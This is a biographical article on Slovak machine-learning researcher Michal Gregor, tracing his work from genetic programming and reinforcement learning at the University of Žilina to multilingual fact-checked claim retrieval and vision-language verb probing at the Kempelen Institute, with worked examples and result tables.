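# Michal Gregor: an AI researcher's career from the University of Žilina to the Kempelen Institute

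## Studies in automation and first machine-learning research, 2006–2017

Michal Gregor is a Slovak machine-learning researcher at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava. He works mostly on large language models and, according to his staff profile, on efficient ways to adapt them to low-resource languages. He came to KInIT in February 2023 from the University of Žilina, where he had begun his studies in 2006.

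Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by adjusting to data or experience, without a programmer writing every rule. A neural network is a machine-learning model made of simple units that pass numbers to one another over weighted connections. Training changes the weights. In reinforcement learning, a system improves its actions by trial and error, guided by a reward. A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict and produce language. A low-resource language is one with little text or labelled data for training models.

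Slovak technical universities award three degrees in sequence. The *bakalár* (Bc.) corresponds to a bachelor's degree and usually takes three years. The *inžinier* (Ing.) is a master's-level engineering degree that usually takes two more, and the PhD. is the research doctorate. The academic title *docent* corresponds to associate professor. A university awards it after a habilitation, a formal procedure with a thesis, reviewers and a committee.

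### Three theses

All three of Gregor's degrees are in automation, the engineering of systems that control machines and processes. The University of Žilina's *Údaje z profesijného životopisu uchádzača habilitačného konania*, a summary of his CV from his habilitation file, lists all his studies under the Department of Control and Information Systems at the Faculty of Electrical Engineering. He studied safe process control for his bachelor's degree from 2006 to 2009, then process control for his Ing. (2011) and doctorate (2014).

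Gregor started research work almost at once. According to his website, he held a student research post at the university's Institute of Competitiveness and Innovations from September 2006 to August 2014. He worked there on a voice control system and later on modular mobile robots, designing and optimising robot configurations in virtual reality. These projects match the subjects of his first two theses so closely that the theses probably drew on them.

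For his bachelor's thesis, *Automatic Speech Recognition System*, Gregor built and tested a neural-network recogniser for isolated units of speech. Isolated speech is easier to recognise because the system does not have to find where one word ends and the next begins, and it is enough for controlling a machine with short commands. Tomáš Michulek supervised the thesis.

Juraj Spalek supervised the other two theses. In the master's thesis, on artificial intelligence methods in the design and control of robots, Gregor turned to genetic programming, a search method that evolves computer programs by selecting, recombining and mutating them. The doctoral thesis, *Control System of an Autonomous Robot for Solving Multi-objective Tasks*, was about reinforcement learning and how to speed it up. Gregor did this partly by building prior knowledge into the system, meaning what a designer knows about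 a problem before training. He also combined the robot's external objectives with internal motivation, such as a reward for encountering something new, in a single motivational system.

Spalek was also Gregor's most frequent co-author in these years, and he chaired the committee for Gregor's habilitation in July 2020, according to the University of Žilina's *Prezenčná listina z verejnej habilitačnej prednášky a obhajoby habilitačnej práce* (2020). According to dblp's publication list, *Michal Gregor*, his work outside robotics in this period includes a 2012 paper with Tomáš Mikluščák and Aleš Janota on using neural networks to predict the routes and destinations of vehicles, a subject close to the department's projects on intelligent transport.

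### Getting genetic programming out of a rut

A genetic programming system keeps a population of programs, each a tree whose branches are operations and whose leaves are inputs or constants. Each program's fitness is its score on the task. Fitter programs are more likely to become parents. Crossover swaps subtrees between two parents, and mutation replaces a randomly chosen subtree with a new one.

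Genetic programming often gets stuck in a local optimum, a program that is better than all its near variants but much worse than the best possible one. Once copies of such a program fill the population, crossover has little new material to combine. In *Fitness-based Adaptive Control of Parameters in Genetic Programming*, Gregor and Spalek (2016) tried several ways of detecting this state and introducing new code. They posted the paper in May 2016, but the work is probably older, because its newest reference dates from 2002 and Gregor's summary of his 2011 master's thesis describes much the same research.

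Their test problem was the artificial ant, which the genetic programming pioneer John Koza had already studied. A simulated ant has to follow an irregular trail of food and can see only the tile directly in front of it. A perfect score on the trail is 89. In Koza's version, the evolved program issues a series of actions, runs to its end and starts again. Gregor and Spalek ran the whole program at every step to choose a single action, so the ant needed an explicit memory of what it had seen and done, which made the task considerably harder. With 500 programs and at most 150 generations, standard genetic programming never reached 89.

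One existing remedy sets each program's mutation rate according to its performance, from high for poor programs to zero for the best one. Gregor and Spalek objected that this excludes the best genetic material from the search. Their alternative protects the best program by copying it unchanged into the next generation, and switches the mutation rate for the whole population between a normal and a high value.

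The signal for the switch is the average fitness of the population. In each generation *i* the system updates a running figure, the "delta sum" *D*, from the average fitness *F*:

D(i) = 0.4 × D(i−1) + [F(i) − F(i−1)] / F(i)

The first term carries over 40% of the previous delta sum, so that one flat generation after a period of improvement does not trigger higher mutation. The second term is the latest change in average fitness, relative to its current level. If the delta sum *D* stays below a threshold for a set number of generations, mutation rises to its high value. It returns to normal as soon as *D* recovers, the best fitness in the population improves, or a fixed number of generations has passed.

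Suppose, using invented numbers, that average fitness starts at 20, the delta sum starts at zero, the threshold is 0.05, and the switch needs three low generations in a row.

| Generation | Average fitness | Relative change | Delta sum | Below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.200 | 0.200 | no |
| 2 | 26 | 0.038 | 0.118 | no |
| 3 | 26 | 0 | 0.047 | yes |
| 4 | 26 | 0 | 0.019 | yes |
| 5 | 26 | 0 | 0.008 | yes |

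After generation 5 the mutation rate jumps, say from 5% to 40%. Average fitness then usually drops, because heavy mutation wrecks many good programs. If average fitness fell to 22, the delta sum would drop to about −0.18, and a recovery in the average could hardly end the episode, so the rule needs the time limit. In the experiments, average fitness tended to climb quickly once the limit had forced mutation back to normal, usually away from the old local optimum.

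The switching rule found a perfect ant in two of five runs. Standard genetic programming found none in five, and the older adaptive method did even worse. This is weak evidence, because if the switching rule and the standard method were equally good and two of their ten runs succeeded, both successes would come from the switching rule about 22% of the time.

The more drastic "flood" mechanism responds to a stalled search by keeping a small part of the population and replacing the rest with newly generated programs. It triggers when the relative gain in average fitness over the level six generations earlier is too small. The system then clears its fitness record so that another flood cannot follow immediately.

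The simple form of the flood did worse than no mechanism at all. Random newcomers score 0, 3 or perhaps 4 on the ant problem. Fitness-proportional selection therefore picks a survivor scoring 60 as a parent twenty times as often as a newcomer scoring 3. Within a generation, the survivors' descendants dominate the population again, with even less variety than before.

Gregor and Spalek tried two fixes. The first raises each fitness score to the power 0.3 for several generations after a flood, which cuts the twenty-to-one advantage in this example to about two and a half to one. It beat the standard method but not the switching rule. The second, the "New Blood" mechanism, requires every mating pair to include at least one newcomer. It worked best, with generally higher top scores than the switching rule, though some runs still got stuck. New code therefore helped only when something forced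 it to mix with the old. Gregor and Spalek tested only the ant problem, so it is unknown whether the ranking would hold on others.

### Running evolved programs faster

Genetic programming runs a great many programs, often many times each. Fitting a formula to 1,000 data points, for example, takes 1,000 evaluations of every candidate formula. Gregor had been building his own system in C++ for some years, and Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Juraj Spalek* lists a 2012 paper in which Gregor, Spalek and Ján Čapák used it to evolve the body shapes of robots. The system executed each program tree directly, node by node. This needed no preparation, but it made local variables cumbersome to handle and repeated runs slow.

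In *Using LLVM-based JIT Compilation in Genetic Programming*, presented at the ELEKTRO conference in 2016, Gregor and Spalek (2017) replaced direct execution with LLVM, the set of compiler tools behind the C and C++ compiler Clang. Their new system translates a tree into LLVM's intermediate code, which resembles assembly language, and can then simplify the code through optimisation steps. Finally, it either interprets the code or compiles it into native machine code just before running it, a method called "just-in-time" (JIT) compilation.

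All this preparation takes time, so the practical question was how often a program must run before the effort pays off. Gregor and Spalek timed a short sample program, translating it afresh up to 500 times, as if for 500 members of a population, and running it between 1 and 1,000 times after each translation. They averaged every measurement over 50 repetitions. The times for 500 translations, in milliseconds, were:

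| Runs per translation | Direct execution | Interpreter | Interpreter, optimised | JIT | JIT, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 42.2 | 60.3 | 102.3 |
| 10 | 39.5 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 79.3 | 111.2 |
| 100 | 364.7 | 202.0 | 129.6 | 256.0 | 188.8 |
| 1,000 | 3,618.6 | 1,854.1 | 852.0 | 1,924.3 | 909.9 |

The old system was fastest for a single run. By ten runs the plain interpreter had overtaken it, and at 1,000 runs the optimised interpreter was more than four times as fast as the old system. JIT compilation, the technique in the paper's title, never came first, which is a little surprising because native code normally runs much faster than interpreted code. Going from 500 to 1,000 runs added 378 and 379 milliseconds to the times of the two optimised versions, so the interpreter led because it started faster. The sample program may also have favoured the optimised versions.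 It consisted of a few sums and products of fixed numbers, some of which an optimiser can work out in advance, whereas a program fitting a formula would receive new data on each run. Gregor and Spalek warned that the results might depend on the length and quality of the code.

### Patras and fuzzy cognitive maps

During his doctorate, Gregor spent April to June 2013 at the University of Patras in Greece on an Erasmus stay. Later that year, he published two papers with the control engineer Peter Groumpos, both on fuzzy cognitive maps.

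A fuzzy cognitive map is a diagram of causes and effects that a computer can run. Each node stands for a concept, such as how far a valve is open or how full a tank is, and holds its current level as a number. Each arrow carries a weight, usually between −1 and 1, for how strongly one concept raises or lowers another. Groumpos and Stylios (2000) give the basic rule as A(s) = f(Wᵀ A(s−1)), where *A* is the list of concept values at step *s* and *W* is the table of weights. The rule adds up the weighted influences on each concept, and the function *f* maps the total to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Repeating the step shows where the system settles.

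Experts usually set the weights by judgement. *Fuzzy Cognitive Map Learning*, a paper from Groumpos's own group, lists reliance on their opinion as a weakness, along with the risk that the map settles into an undesired state. As a remedy, it presents nonlinear Hebbian learning, which adapts a rule from neural networks. Roughly, a connection changes according to how active the two concepts at its ends are together. The method is unsupervised, so it does not learn from examples of correct output.

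In *Training Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Using Gradient-Based Supervised Learning*, Gregor and Groumpos (2013) applied two methods from neural networks, the delta rule and backpropagation. The delta rule compares the output with a target and shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation passes the error back to weights further from the output. In an invented example, a valve at 0.8 acts on a tank level through a weight of 0.5. With the sigmoid, a common activation function, the level comes out at about 0.60. If the correct value is 0.65, the delta rule with a step size of 1 raises the weight to about 0.51, and repeating the step moves it towards 0.77, where the error disappears.

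In simulations the new method beat nonlinear Hebbian learning by "several orders of magnitude". Some of that margin is probably because the new method trains on target values and nonlinear Hebbian learning does not. The gain is real wherever target values exist, but it does not help an engineer who has only expert opinion.

The second paper, *Tuning the position of a fuzzy cognitive map attractor using back propagation through time* (Gregor and Groumpos, 2013), was about a map's attractor, the state in which it comes to rest. Gregor and Groumpos treated the map's repeated updates as a chain and sent the error back along it, so that training could place the attractor where the designer wanted it. They again reported better results than with Hebbian learning.

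Unlike a neural network's weights, which may take any size, the weights of a causal map have to make sense as causes. In *Using Weight Constraints and Masking to Improve Fuzzy Cognitive Map Models* (2017), Gregor, Groumpos and Milan Gregor returned to such differences and designed a training method around them. Gradient methods are still used in the field. *Learning of fuzzy cognitive map models without training data* (2025) uses approximate gradients to find weights that keep a map's outputs within chosen intervals, without any training examples.

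### Curiosity and prior knowledge

A reinforcement learner has to divide its time between actions that have worked before and actions it has hardly tried. The usual solutions rely on chance. Under the ε-greedy policy, for instance, the learner takes a random action a small fraction of the time. In *Novelty detector for reinforcement learning based on forecasting*, Gregor and Spalek (2014) used novelty to guide exploration instead. They built their novelty detector on a neural network trained to forecast. Such detectors generally treat a situation as new to the learner if the network predicts it badly. Learning with their detector could outperform learning with an earlier kind, which used a self-organising map whose response to familiar inputs gradually weakens.

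That first version worked with V-learning, in which the learner estimates how good each situation is. Four months later, Gregor and Spalek (2014) improved the design in *Curiosity-driven exploration in reinforcement learning* and examined the problems of applying it to SARSA and Q-learning, two standard methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation. This was the internal motivation of the doctoral thesis Gregor completed the same year.

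Curiosity guides a robot's exploration but does not supply knowledge of what tends to work. *Log-learning* (Gregor and Spalek, 2015) addressed this other half of the thesis. Gregor and Spalek noted that research on reinforcement learning typically assumes an agent that starts as a blank slate, and that many complex tasks are intractable for such an agent. Log-learning encodes knowledge of useful partial behaviours in advance. For example, a delivery robot might start out knowing how to follow a wall but still have to learn by trial and error when doing so helps it reach its destination. The method gives up some generality and requires the designer to know something useful beforehand, but it leaves the learner with less to discover.

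Gregor and Spalek called the four-page paper a preliminary study. dblp shows no sequel under that name, though its list of Gregor's work is incomplete. On his website, Gregor still counts the paper's underlying problem, the use of prior knowledge in machine learning, among his "big long-term interests".

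## Research posts, stays abroad and associate professorship, 2014–2023

After his doctorate, Gregor stayed at the University of Žilina for another eight and a half years, usually working for two parts of it at once. Gregor's website gives these dates:

| Period | Workplace |
|---|---|
| August 2014 – June 2021 | Department of Control and Information Systems |
| September 2014 – December 2016 | University Science Park |
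| January 2017 – "Present" | Institute of Competitiveness and Innovations |
| July 2021 – January 2023 | Department of Control and Information Systems, as associate professor |

The website still shows the Institute post as current, but its latest dated entries are from 2024, so he may have left since.

The department specialises in the safe control of transport and industry, especially railway signalling. The 2020 edition of its annual report, the University of Žilina's *Department of Control and Information Systems*, lists 14 teaching staff and two research fellows, Gregor and Dušan Nemec.

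### Robots, factories and traffic lights

Gregor's largest responsibility at the department was coordinating the University of Žilina's part of a project to design an automated robotic assembly cell (APVV-16-0006). František Duchoň of the Slovak University of Technology in Bratislava led the project, which ran from July 2017 to June 2020.

The plan was to mount a robot arm on a platform that could navigate an unfamiliar space on its own, and to have the arm handle objects while the platform was moving. Any error in the platform's position would also misplace the hand, so the arm was to be compliant, meaning that it gives way when it touches something. As an invented example, suppose the hand is 2 millimetres too far forward when it meets a part. A stiff arm that pushes back with 100 newtons per millimetre would press on the part with 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20-kilogram load, while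 an arm with one hundredth of that stiffness would press with 2 newtons. A compliant arm is also safer for people working next to it.

On 25 June 2020, in the last week of the project, Gregor, Marián Hruboš, Aleš Janota and Nemec applied for a patent on an "intelligent audiovisual interface of a flexible robot". The timing and subject suggest that the interface came from work on the assembly cell. A year later, Gregor, Janota and Hruboš published a paper with Roman Michalík on controlling the motion of YuMi, a two-armed ABB robot that can work alongside people. The department had one in its robotics laboratory.

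Gregor also wrote most of his other robotics papers from these years with department colleagues. One of them, from 2019, improved Hybrid A*, a method for planning a robot's path. A simple planner that searches a grid can produce corners too sharp for a robot with car-like steering, so Hybrid A* builds the path from short arcs and straight lines that the robot can drive. Another paper dealt with estimating speed from an odometer. If an odometer counts in whole millimetres and the robot reads it every hundredth of a second, an error of one count changes the calculated speed by 0.1 metres per second. The paper's solution was to fit a curve to the readings, which smooths out such jumps.

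At the Institute, Gregor worked on transport inside factories, including an adaptive system of internal logistics and an autonomous logistics vehicle. A 2019 paper he wrote with Lukáš Ďurica and others used a delegate multi-agent system to plan products' routes through a modular production line. In this system, each product sends out small software agents, much as an ant colony sends out scouts. Some agents explore possible routes, and others reserve time on the machines along the chosen route. Reservations expire unless the product keeps renewing them, so if a machine breaks down, the products change route without a central plan.

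In 2019 he returned to evolutionary methods in a paper with Janota and his former student Lukáš Slováček on fixed-time traffic lights, which repeat the same cycle whatever the traffic. They used evolution strategies, which usually evolve a list of numbers instead of a whole program. For a junction, the numbers could be the lengths of the green phases.

The University of Žilina's *Description of the Field of Habilitation Proceedings and Inauguration Proceedings* gives some idea of how much of this was his own work. It names five papers to represent Gregor's research and assigns him a share of each:

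| Year | Subject | Gregor's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Predicting vehicles' routes | 40% |
| 2013 | Training fuzzy cognitive maps | 75% |
| 2016 | Collisions between a robot and its surroundings | 9% |
| 2019 | Routes through a production line | 26% |
| 2020 | Drivers' acoustic comfort | 25% |

His two largest shares are in papers from his doctoral years. He later contributed to work by larger teams, including a team of nine on the collision paper.

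### Parking spaces in Shanghai and Glasgow

Two of Gregor's three research stays in this period were part of SENSIBLE, an EU-funded staff exchange on sensors and data processing in smart buildings. It ran from 2017 to 2021 under Ivan Glesk of the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. Gregor spent February and March 2018 at Tongji University in Shanghai and September to December 2019 at Strathclyde, working on car parks at both.

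The basic task was binary classification, in which a neural network receives a picture of one parking space and classifies it as occupied or free. In Shanghai he also worked on detection, in which the network finds the vehicles in a picture of the whole car park. Detection does not require knowing where the marked spaces are, but it is harder because the network must determine how many vehicles there are and where each one is.

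Both tasks normally need thousands of pictures labelled by hand, and people make mistakes. At Tongji, Gregor looked at how to use such imperfectly labelled data. How much harm the mistakes do depends on their pattern. If 10% of the labels are wrong purely at random, about 900 of 1,000 pictures of occupied spaces are labelled "occupied", and a well-trained network learns to give such pictures a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1. Its decisions remain correct because 0.9 is still well above the usual cut-off of 0.5. But if the people labelling the pictures regularly overlook dark cars in the shade, the network learns to overlook them too. Wrong labels also distort test results, so even a perfect classifier scores only about 90% when 10% of the test labels are randomly wrong.

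At Strathclyde, Gregor turned to synthetic data, in this case computer-generated pictures. The program that places a car in a scene also records its position, so every label is correct and nobody has to add it by hand. However, a network trained on these pictures may learn the look of computer graphics and then fail on real photographs. A common remedy is to vary the colours, lighting and camera angles at random so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. In the same year, Gregor's intern Sylvain Courty, from the University of Angers, worked on a closely related topic, the probabilistic generation of synthetic data for object detection.

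Synthetic data also fits Gregor's older interest in prior knowledge, because the designer builds knowledge of what cars and car parks look like into the generator. It is unclear how accurate his classifiers became. dblp's incomplete list of his publications has no paper on parking.

### Car noise at Berkeley

Between these two stays, from September 2018 to February 2019, Gregor was a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. He took part in VeHICaL, a Berkeley-led project on systems that people and machines control together, such as partly automated cars. He worked in the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research laboratory and the Human-Assistive Robotic Technologies laboratory. His co-authors there included the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy, who was born in Bratislava, and the Brazilian computer scientist Erickson Nascimento.

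The team's subject was the noise inside a car and its effect on the people in it. Gregor describes his part as modelling human drivers, studying the psychoacoustic side of driving, and using deep reinforcement learning to reduce "psychoacoustic annoyance". Psychoacoustics is the study of how people perceive sound. Annoyance depends on more than volume, since a high-pitched hiss or a rough rattle bothers people more than a steady hum of the same loudness. A widely used formula by the acousticians Eberhard Zwicker and Hugo Fastl expresses this as

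annoyance = N × (1 + √(s² + r²))

Here *N* is the perceived loudness, *s* rises with the sharpness of the sound, and *r* rises with its roughness and fluctuation. For example, if *N* is 20, *s* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.4, the square root is 0.5 and the annoyance is 30. Removing only the sharpness would lower the annoyance to 28.

The work led to two papers. In the first, presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2019, Edson Araujo, Gregor, Isabella Huang, Nascimento and Bajcsy modelled how annoying noise affects driving style and passengers' comfort. In the second, Nascimento, Bajcsy, Gregor, Huang, Ismael Villegas and Gregorij Kurillo used deep reinforcement learning to develop a method for making drivers more comfortable. The second paper appeared online in 2020 and in a 2021 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*.

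Gregor wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network with many layers to choose actions or estimate their value, so it can handle situations too varied to list in a table. A designer has to define what the system observes (the state), the actions it can take, and the reward. In a simple hypothetical version of the noise problem, the state could be the car's speed, the road surface and the current noise, and the actions could be to speed up, slow down or hold the speed.

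The reward is the difficult part. If it penalised only noise, the best policy would be to park with the engine off, so it must also penalise delay. Suppose that a 10-kilometre stretch of rough road takes 6 minutes at 100 km/h, with 30 points of annoyance per minute, or 7.5 minutes at 80 km/h, with 22 points per minute. The slower drive is better on noise alone, with a total of 165 points against 180. If each minute on the road adds another 10 points, both speeds total 240. With any larger time penalty, the learner should choose the faster speed. What the system learns therefore depends heavily on how its designer weighs comfort against time.

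Such a learner generally needs far more attempts than anyone could drive on a real road, which is one reason to model drivers and noise first. During the stay, Gregor gave an invited talk on adapting a vehicle to its acoustics for the driver's comfort, first at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and then at the Toyota Research Institute, both in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The minutes of his habilitation committee at the University of Žilina, *Zápis z rokovania habilitačnej komisie na udelenie titulu docent*, list both talks.

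### The habilitation

The formal procedure for the title of docent began while Gregor was in Glasgow. On 28 October 2019 the faculty's Scientific Council, a body of professors and outside experts, voted on his committee and reviewers. The University of Žilina's *Zápis z 10. zasadnutia Vedeckej rady Fakulty elektrotechniky a informačných technológií* (2019) records the results. The same agenda included a proposal to give Bajcsy an honorary doctorate.

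Juraj Spalek, the head of the department and Gregor's former doctoral supervisor, chaired the committee. The other members were Duchoň, who was leading the assembly cell project, and Marek Bundzel of the Technical University of Košice. The three reviewers were Pavel Važan from the Slovak University of Technology, Štefan Kozák from the Pan-European University in Bratislava, and Ján Vaščák from Košice. Kozák received two votes against, and the council approved everyone else unanimously.

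Automation is a small field in Slovakia. At the same meeting, the council approved Duchoň and Bundzel as reviewers for one of Gregor's colleagues, and Važan and Vaščák as committee members for another.

The council also chose the subject of Gregor's public lecture from three proposals. It gave 22 votes to a lecture on embeddings, few-shot learning and face clustering, six to one on deep reinforcement learning, the subject of his thesis, and two to one on tuning a model's settings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for an input such as a photograph of a face. Training places embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people far apart. The system can then recognise someone new from a few photographs, which is few-shot learning, or group unlabelled photographs by person, which is clustering.

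The thesis was titled *Towards Intelligent Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Kozák submitted his review on 20 December 2019, Važan on 8 January 2020 and Vaščák on 27 January. All three assessed Gregor's work positively and recommended that the procedure continue.

Because of the pandemic, the university banned habilitation proceedings from 30 March 2020 until 1 June. Gregor gave his lecture and defended the thesis on 22 July, a few days after the ten-month legal deadline. Važan and Vaščák attended in person and Kozák online.

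The committee judged the lecture very good and recommended that Gregor receive the title. It credited him with more than 50 publications at the time of his application, six of them in journals indexed by the Current Contents database. In the Web of Science database, he had 38 citations by other researchers and an h-index of 4, meaning that four of his papers had at least four citations each. These figures are modest, though the Berkeley journal paper was too new to have added much to them.

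On 11 November 2020 the Scientific Council voted to award the title and to send the proposal to the rector. According to the University of Žilina's *Zápis z 1. online zasadnutia Vedeckej rady Fakulty elektrotechniky a informačných technológií* (2020), 36 members voted in favour and none against, with three invalid votes. Nobody voted against any of the other three candidates for a title that day either.

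The rector probably awarded the title before the end of the year. The department's report for 2020 lists one of its two research fellows as a docent, probably Gregor, since Nemec's habilitation appears to have come later. The report also lists Jozef Hrbček, whose title the council approved at the same meeting, as an associate professor.

### Associate professor and departure

After receiving the title, Gregor remained a research fellow until June 2021 and became an associate professor in July. The university also made him one of five guarantors of habilitation in automation, who were responsible for the quality and development of the field in which he had recently been a candidate.

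He held the post for 19 months, until 31 January 2023, and started at KInIT in February. The 2023 edition of the University of Žilina department's report, *Department of Control and Information Systems*, still names him as coordinator of a project on teaching artificial intelligence that ran until December of that year. It also lists him as a participant in projects on rescue robots and intelligent transport.

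Some of the department's foreign contacts may have depended on Gregor. In 2020 it listed Berkeley, Tongji and the University of Patras, where he had stayed as a doctoral student, among its informal academic partners. None of the three is on the 2023 list, although Strathclyde remained a formal partner. The department and Slovakia's National Centre of Robotics both made him an honorary member in 2023.

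## Language and vision-language research at the Kempelen Institute since 2023

KInIT combines research with doctoral training and joint projects with companies. Gregor's title there varies between pages, all of them undated. His own CV, whose latest entries are from 2024, lists him as "Researcher – Expert". KInIT's mentor page lists him as "Lead researcher" and describes him as an expert researcher. According to a speaker profile for the ITAPA conference, he coordinates the research side of KInIT's language team. An apparently older staff page and KInIT's current one both list him only as "Researcher". The current page probably dates from 2026, because it includes reviewing for a 2027 competition. "Expert" may be a grade and the coordination an extra duty, in which case the titles do not conflict.

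DisAI, an EU-funded project on AI and language technology against disinformation, helped fund all six of Gregor's papers described below. It is a "Twinning" project, which links an institution in a country with weaker research performance to stronger ones abroad. Gregor's co-authors on its papers include Simon Ostermann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), and Qiwei Peng and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen. In June 2024, he spent two weeks at DFKI in Saarbrücken working on the multilingual part of the project.

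His KInIT colleague Marián Šimko co-wrote four of the six papers. Gregor is not listed first on any of them, and KInIT describes his role in only one, as co-organiser and reviewer of a research competition.

### Matching new posts with old fact-checks

False stories travel between countries, so a claim that is new in Slovakia may already have a fact-check in English. Fact-checked claim retrieval is the task of finding it. Take an invented Slovak post, "Austrália zakázala hotovosť. Čoskoro to príde aj k nám!" ("Australia has banned cash. It will soon come here too!"). The search could go like this:

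1. In advance, an embedding model turns every claim in a database of fact-checks into a list of numbers.
2. The same model turns the post into a list of numbers. Its training covered many languages, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if one is in Slovak and the other in English.
3. The system calculates the cosine similarity between the post *a* and each claim *b*, which is (a · b) / (|a| |b|). With only two numbers per text, a post at (0.6, 0.8) and a claim at (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, while a claim at (1, 0) scores 0.6.
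4. The system ranks the claims and keeps the top ten, for example.
5. A large language model reads the post with each of these claims and classifies the claim as relevant or irrelevant.
6. A human fact-checker reads what is left.

The fifth step is there because similar texts can make different claims. Fact-checks of "Australia has banned cash payments" and "Australia is withdrawing its 100-dollar note" might score 0.91 and 0.90, but only the one about the ban would help with this post.

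KInIT's studies use the MultiClaim dataset, which *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues, 2023) introduced soon after Gregor arrived. He did not co-write the paper. The dataset contains about 206,000 fact-checked claims in 39 languages and 28,000 social media posts in 27, with 31,000 links between them from professional fact-checkers. Many valid links are missing, because a fact-check usually cites only a few of the posts that repeat a claim.

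### Seven models in 20 languages

In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested how well language models perform the fifth step. Because of the missing links, they had six people judge 16,000 pairs of posts and claims. For half the pairs, they took 40 posts in each of 20 languages and matched each post with the ten claims in the same language that an embedding model ranked highest. The other half paired posts and claims in different languages, covering 20 combinations, including Slovak posts with English fact-checks.

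The annotators found 16% of the pairs relevant. A program that always answered "irrelevant" would therefore be right 84% of the time, so Vykopal and colleagues scored the models by macro F1. For each class, F1 combines precision *P* (the share of the program's answers for that class that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of the class it finds) as 2PR / (P + R). Macro F1 is the average over the two classes. That program would get an F1 of about 0.91 for irrelevant pairs and 0 for relevant ones, which gives a macro F1 of about 46 on a scale of 100.

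Each model's best scores under five kinds of prompt, with all texts in their original languages, were:

| Model | Parameters | Same language | Different languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 104 billion | 83.2 | 79.1 |
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 81.7 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 80.7 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 77.9 | 72.1 |
| Mistral v3 | 7 billion | 73.0 | 67.4 |
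| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 71.8 | 69.7 |

The small Qwen model came close to the top models when prompted to reason step by step. Mistral Large and the bigger Qwen did best with ten solved examples in the prompt. With the same kind of prompt, the small Llama scored 48 and 42, about as badly as always answering "irrelevant".

Results were weaker for Slavic languages, Hungarian and Burmese. Machine translation into English raised the small models' average from 66.7 to 71.3 when post and claim shared a language, and the large models' from 74.1 to 76.9. Some differences between languages remained after translation, so they probably came from the posts and claims. Vykopal and colleagues reviewed 420 wrong answers and found that in about 65% the model had matched a post with a claim that shared only its topic, such as vaccination.

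The seven models date from 2024 or earlier. A follow-up study, *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2025), tested six models, most of them newer, on the same 16,000 pairs. Qwen3, with 14 billion parameters, scored 85.2 within one language, more than any of the much larger models in the first study. Across languages it scored 78.2, below Mistral Large.

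### A competition and two kinds of bias

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language technology. Gregor co-organised Task 7 of the 2025 edition, on retrieving fact-checked claims. For each post, a system had to return ten claims, and it succeeded if at least one was a correct match. Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) report in *SemEval-2025 Task 7* that 179 participants registered and 31 teams made 52 test submissions.

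The winning team, PINGAN AI, succeeded for 96.0% of posts when the post and claim were in the same language, and for 85.9% in the crosslingual track. The organisers' best baselines reached 85.9% and 70.5%. Many of the leading teams trained their embedding models to move each post closer to its matching claim and further from others. Training on "hard negatives", wrong claims that look right, improved results further. Translating everything into English worked about as well as using a multilingual model on the original texts.

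Peng and colleagues concluded that languages absent from the training data remain a big challenge, because scores were generally lower for Polish and Turkish, which they had added only for the test. But the winner's lowest score was for English, at 91.6%, compared with 92.6% for Polish, even though the training data included thousands of English posts. The size of the database probably matters too, since systems had to search 145,287 claims to match an English post and 583 to match a Thai one.

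The crosslingual result is also limited in scope, since Hindi posts with English claims made up 44% of the test pairs and none of the pairs included Slovak.

The 2025 bias study looked at two ways such systems can go wrong. One is "language bias", which means that a model works better in some languages than in others. To measure one form of it, Vykopal and colleagues translated the instructions into the languages of the posts and claims. When the prompt didn't explain the task, Qwen3 14B scored 9.2 points lower than with English instructions. Gemma 3 27B, given a description of the task, scored 10.9 points higher. A multilingual service would therefore need to test each model before choosing a language for its instructions.

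"Retrieval bias" means a system returns some claims too often, regardless of the post's topic. The embedding model Multilingual E5 ranked a correct claim first for only 38.8% of posts, although one was in its top 20 for 88.5%. The result it ranked first most often, for 12 posts, was a fragment of JavaScript that had got into the database by mistake. The study also found that claims about COVID-19 and Ukraine came up often, but this is less clear evidence of bias because many of the posts may have been about those subjects.

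Filtering the results with Qwen3 8B raised first-place success to 63.1%. Filtering with Gemma 3 12B reached only 42.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B made practically no difference.

### Do vision-language models understand verbs?

Gregor has also worked on vision-language models, neural networks that process images and text together. Ivana Beňová, of KInIT and the Brno University of Technology, is the first author of both papers described here.

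A common test gives a model a picture and a caption and checks whether it classifies them as a match. Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021) used this test in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* and found that models failed more often on verbs than on other parts of speech. Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024) argued in *Beyond Image-Text Matching* that the test can mislead. In one example, the model LXMERT correctly rejected "The person ran on the trail" for a picture of someone walking, but its decision depended mostly on the words "person" and "trail".

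Their alternative, guided masking, hides the verb in a correct caption, as in "A person ___ on a trail", and has the model fill the gap. The answer counts as correct if the original verb, in any grammatical form, is among the model's five most likely words. Beňová and colleagues then repeated the test with parts of the picture removed. They tried four models on two collections of pictures, and added BERT, a language model that had never seen images, for comparison:

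| Input | SVO-Probes | V-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 73.9–74.6% | 80.2–81.3% |
| Picture without the subject | 71.5–72.2% | 78.5–79.8% |
| No picture | 59.6–62.9% | 72.5–76.3% |
| BERT, text only | 36.1% | 58.5% |

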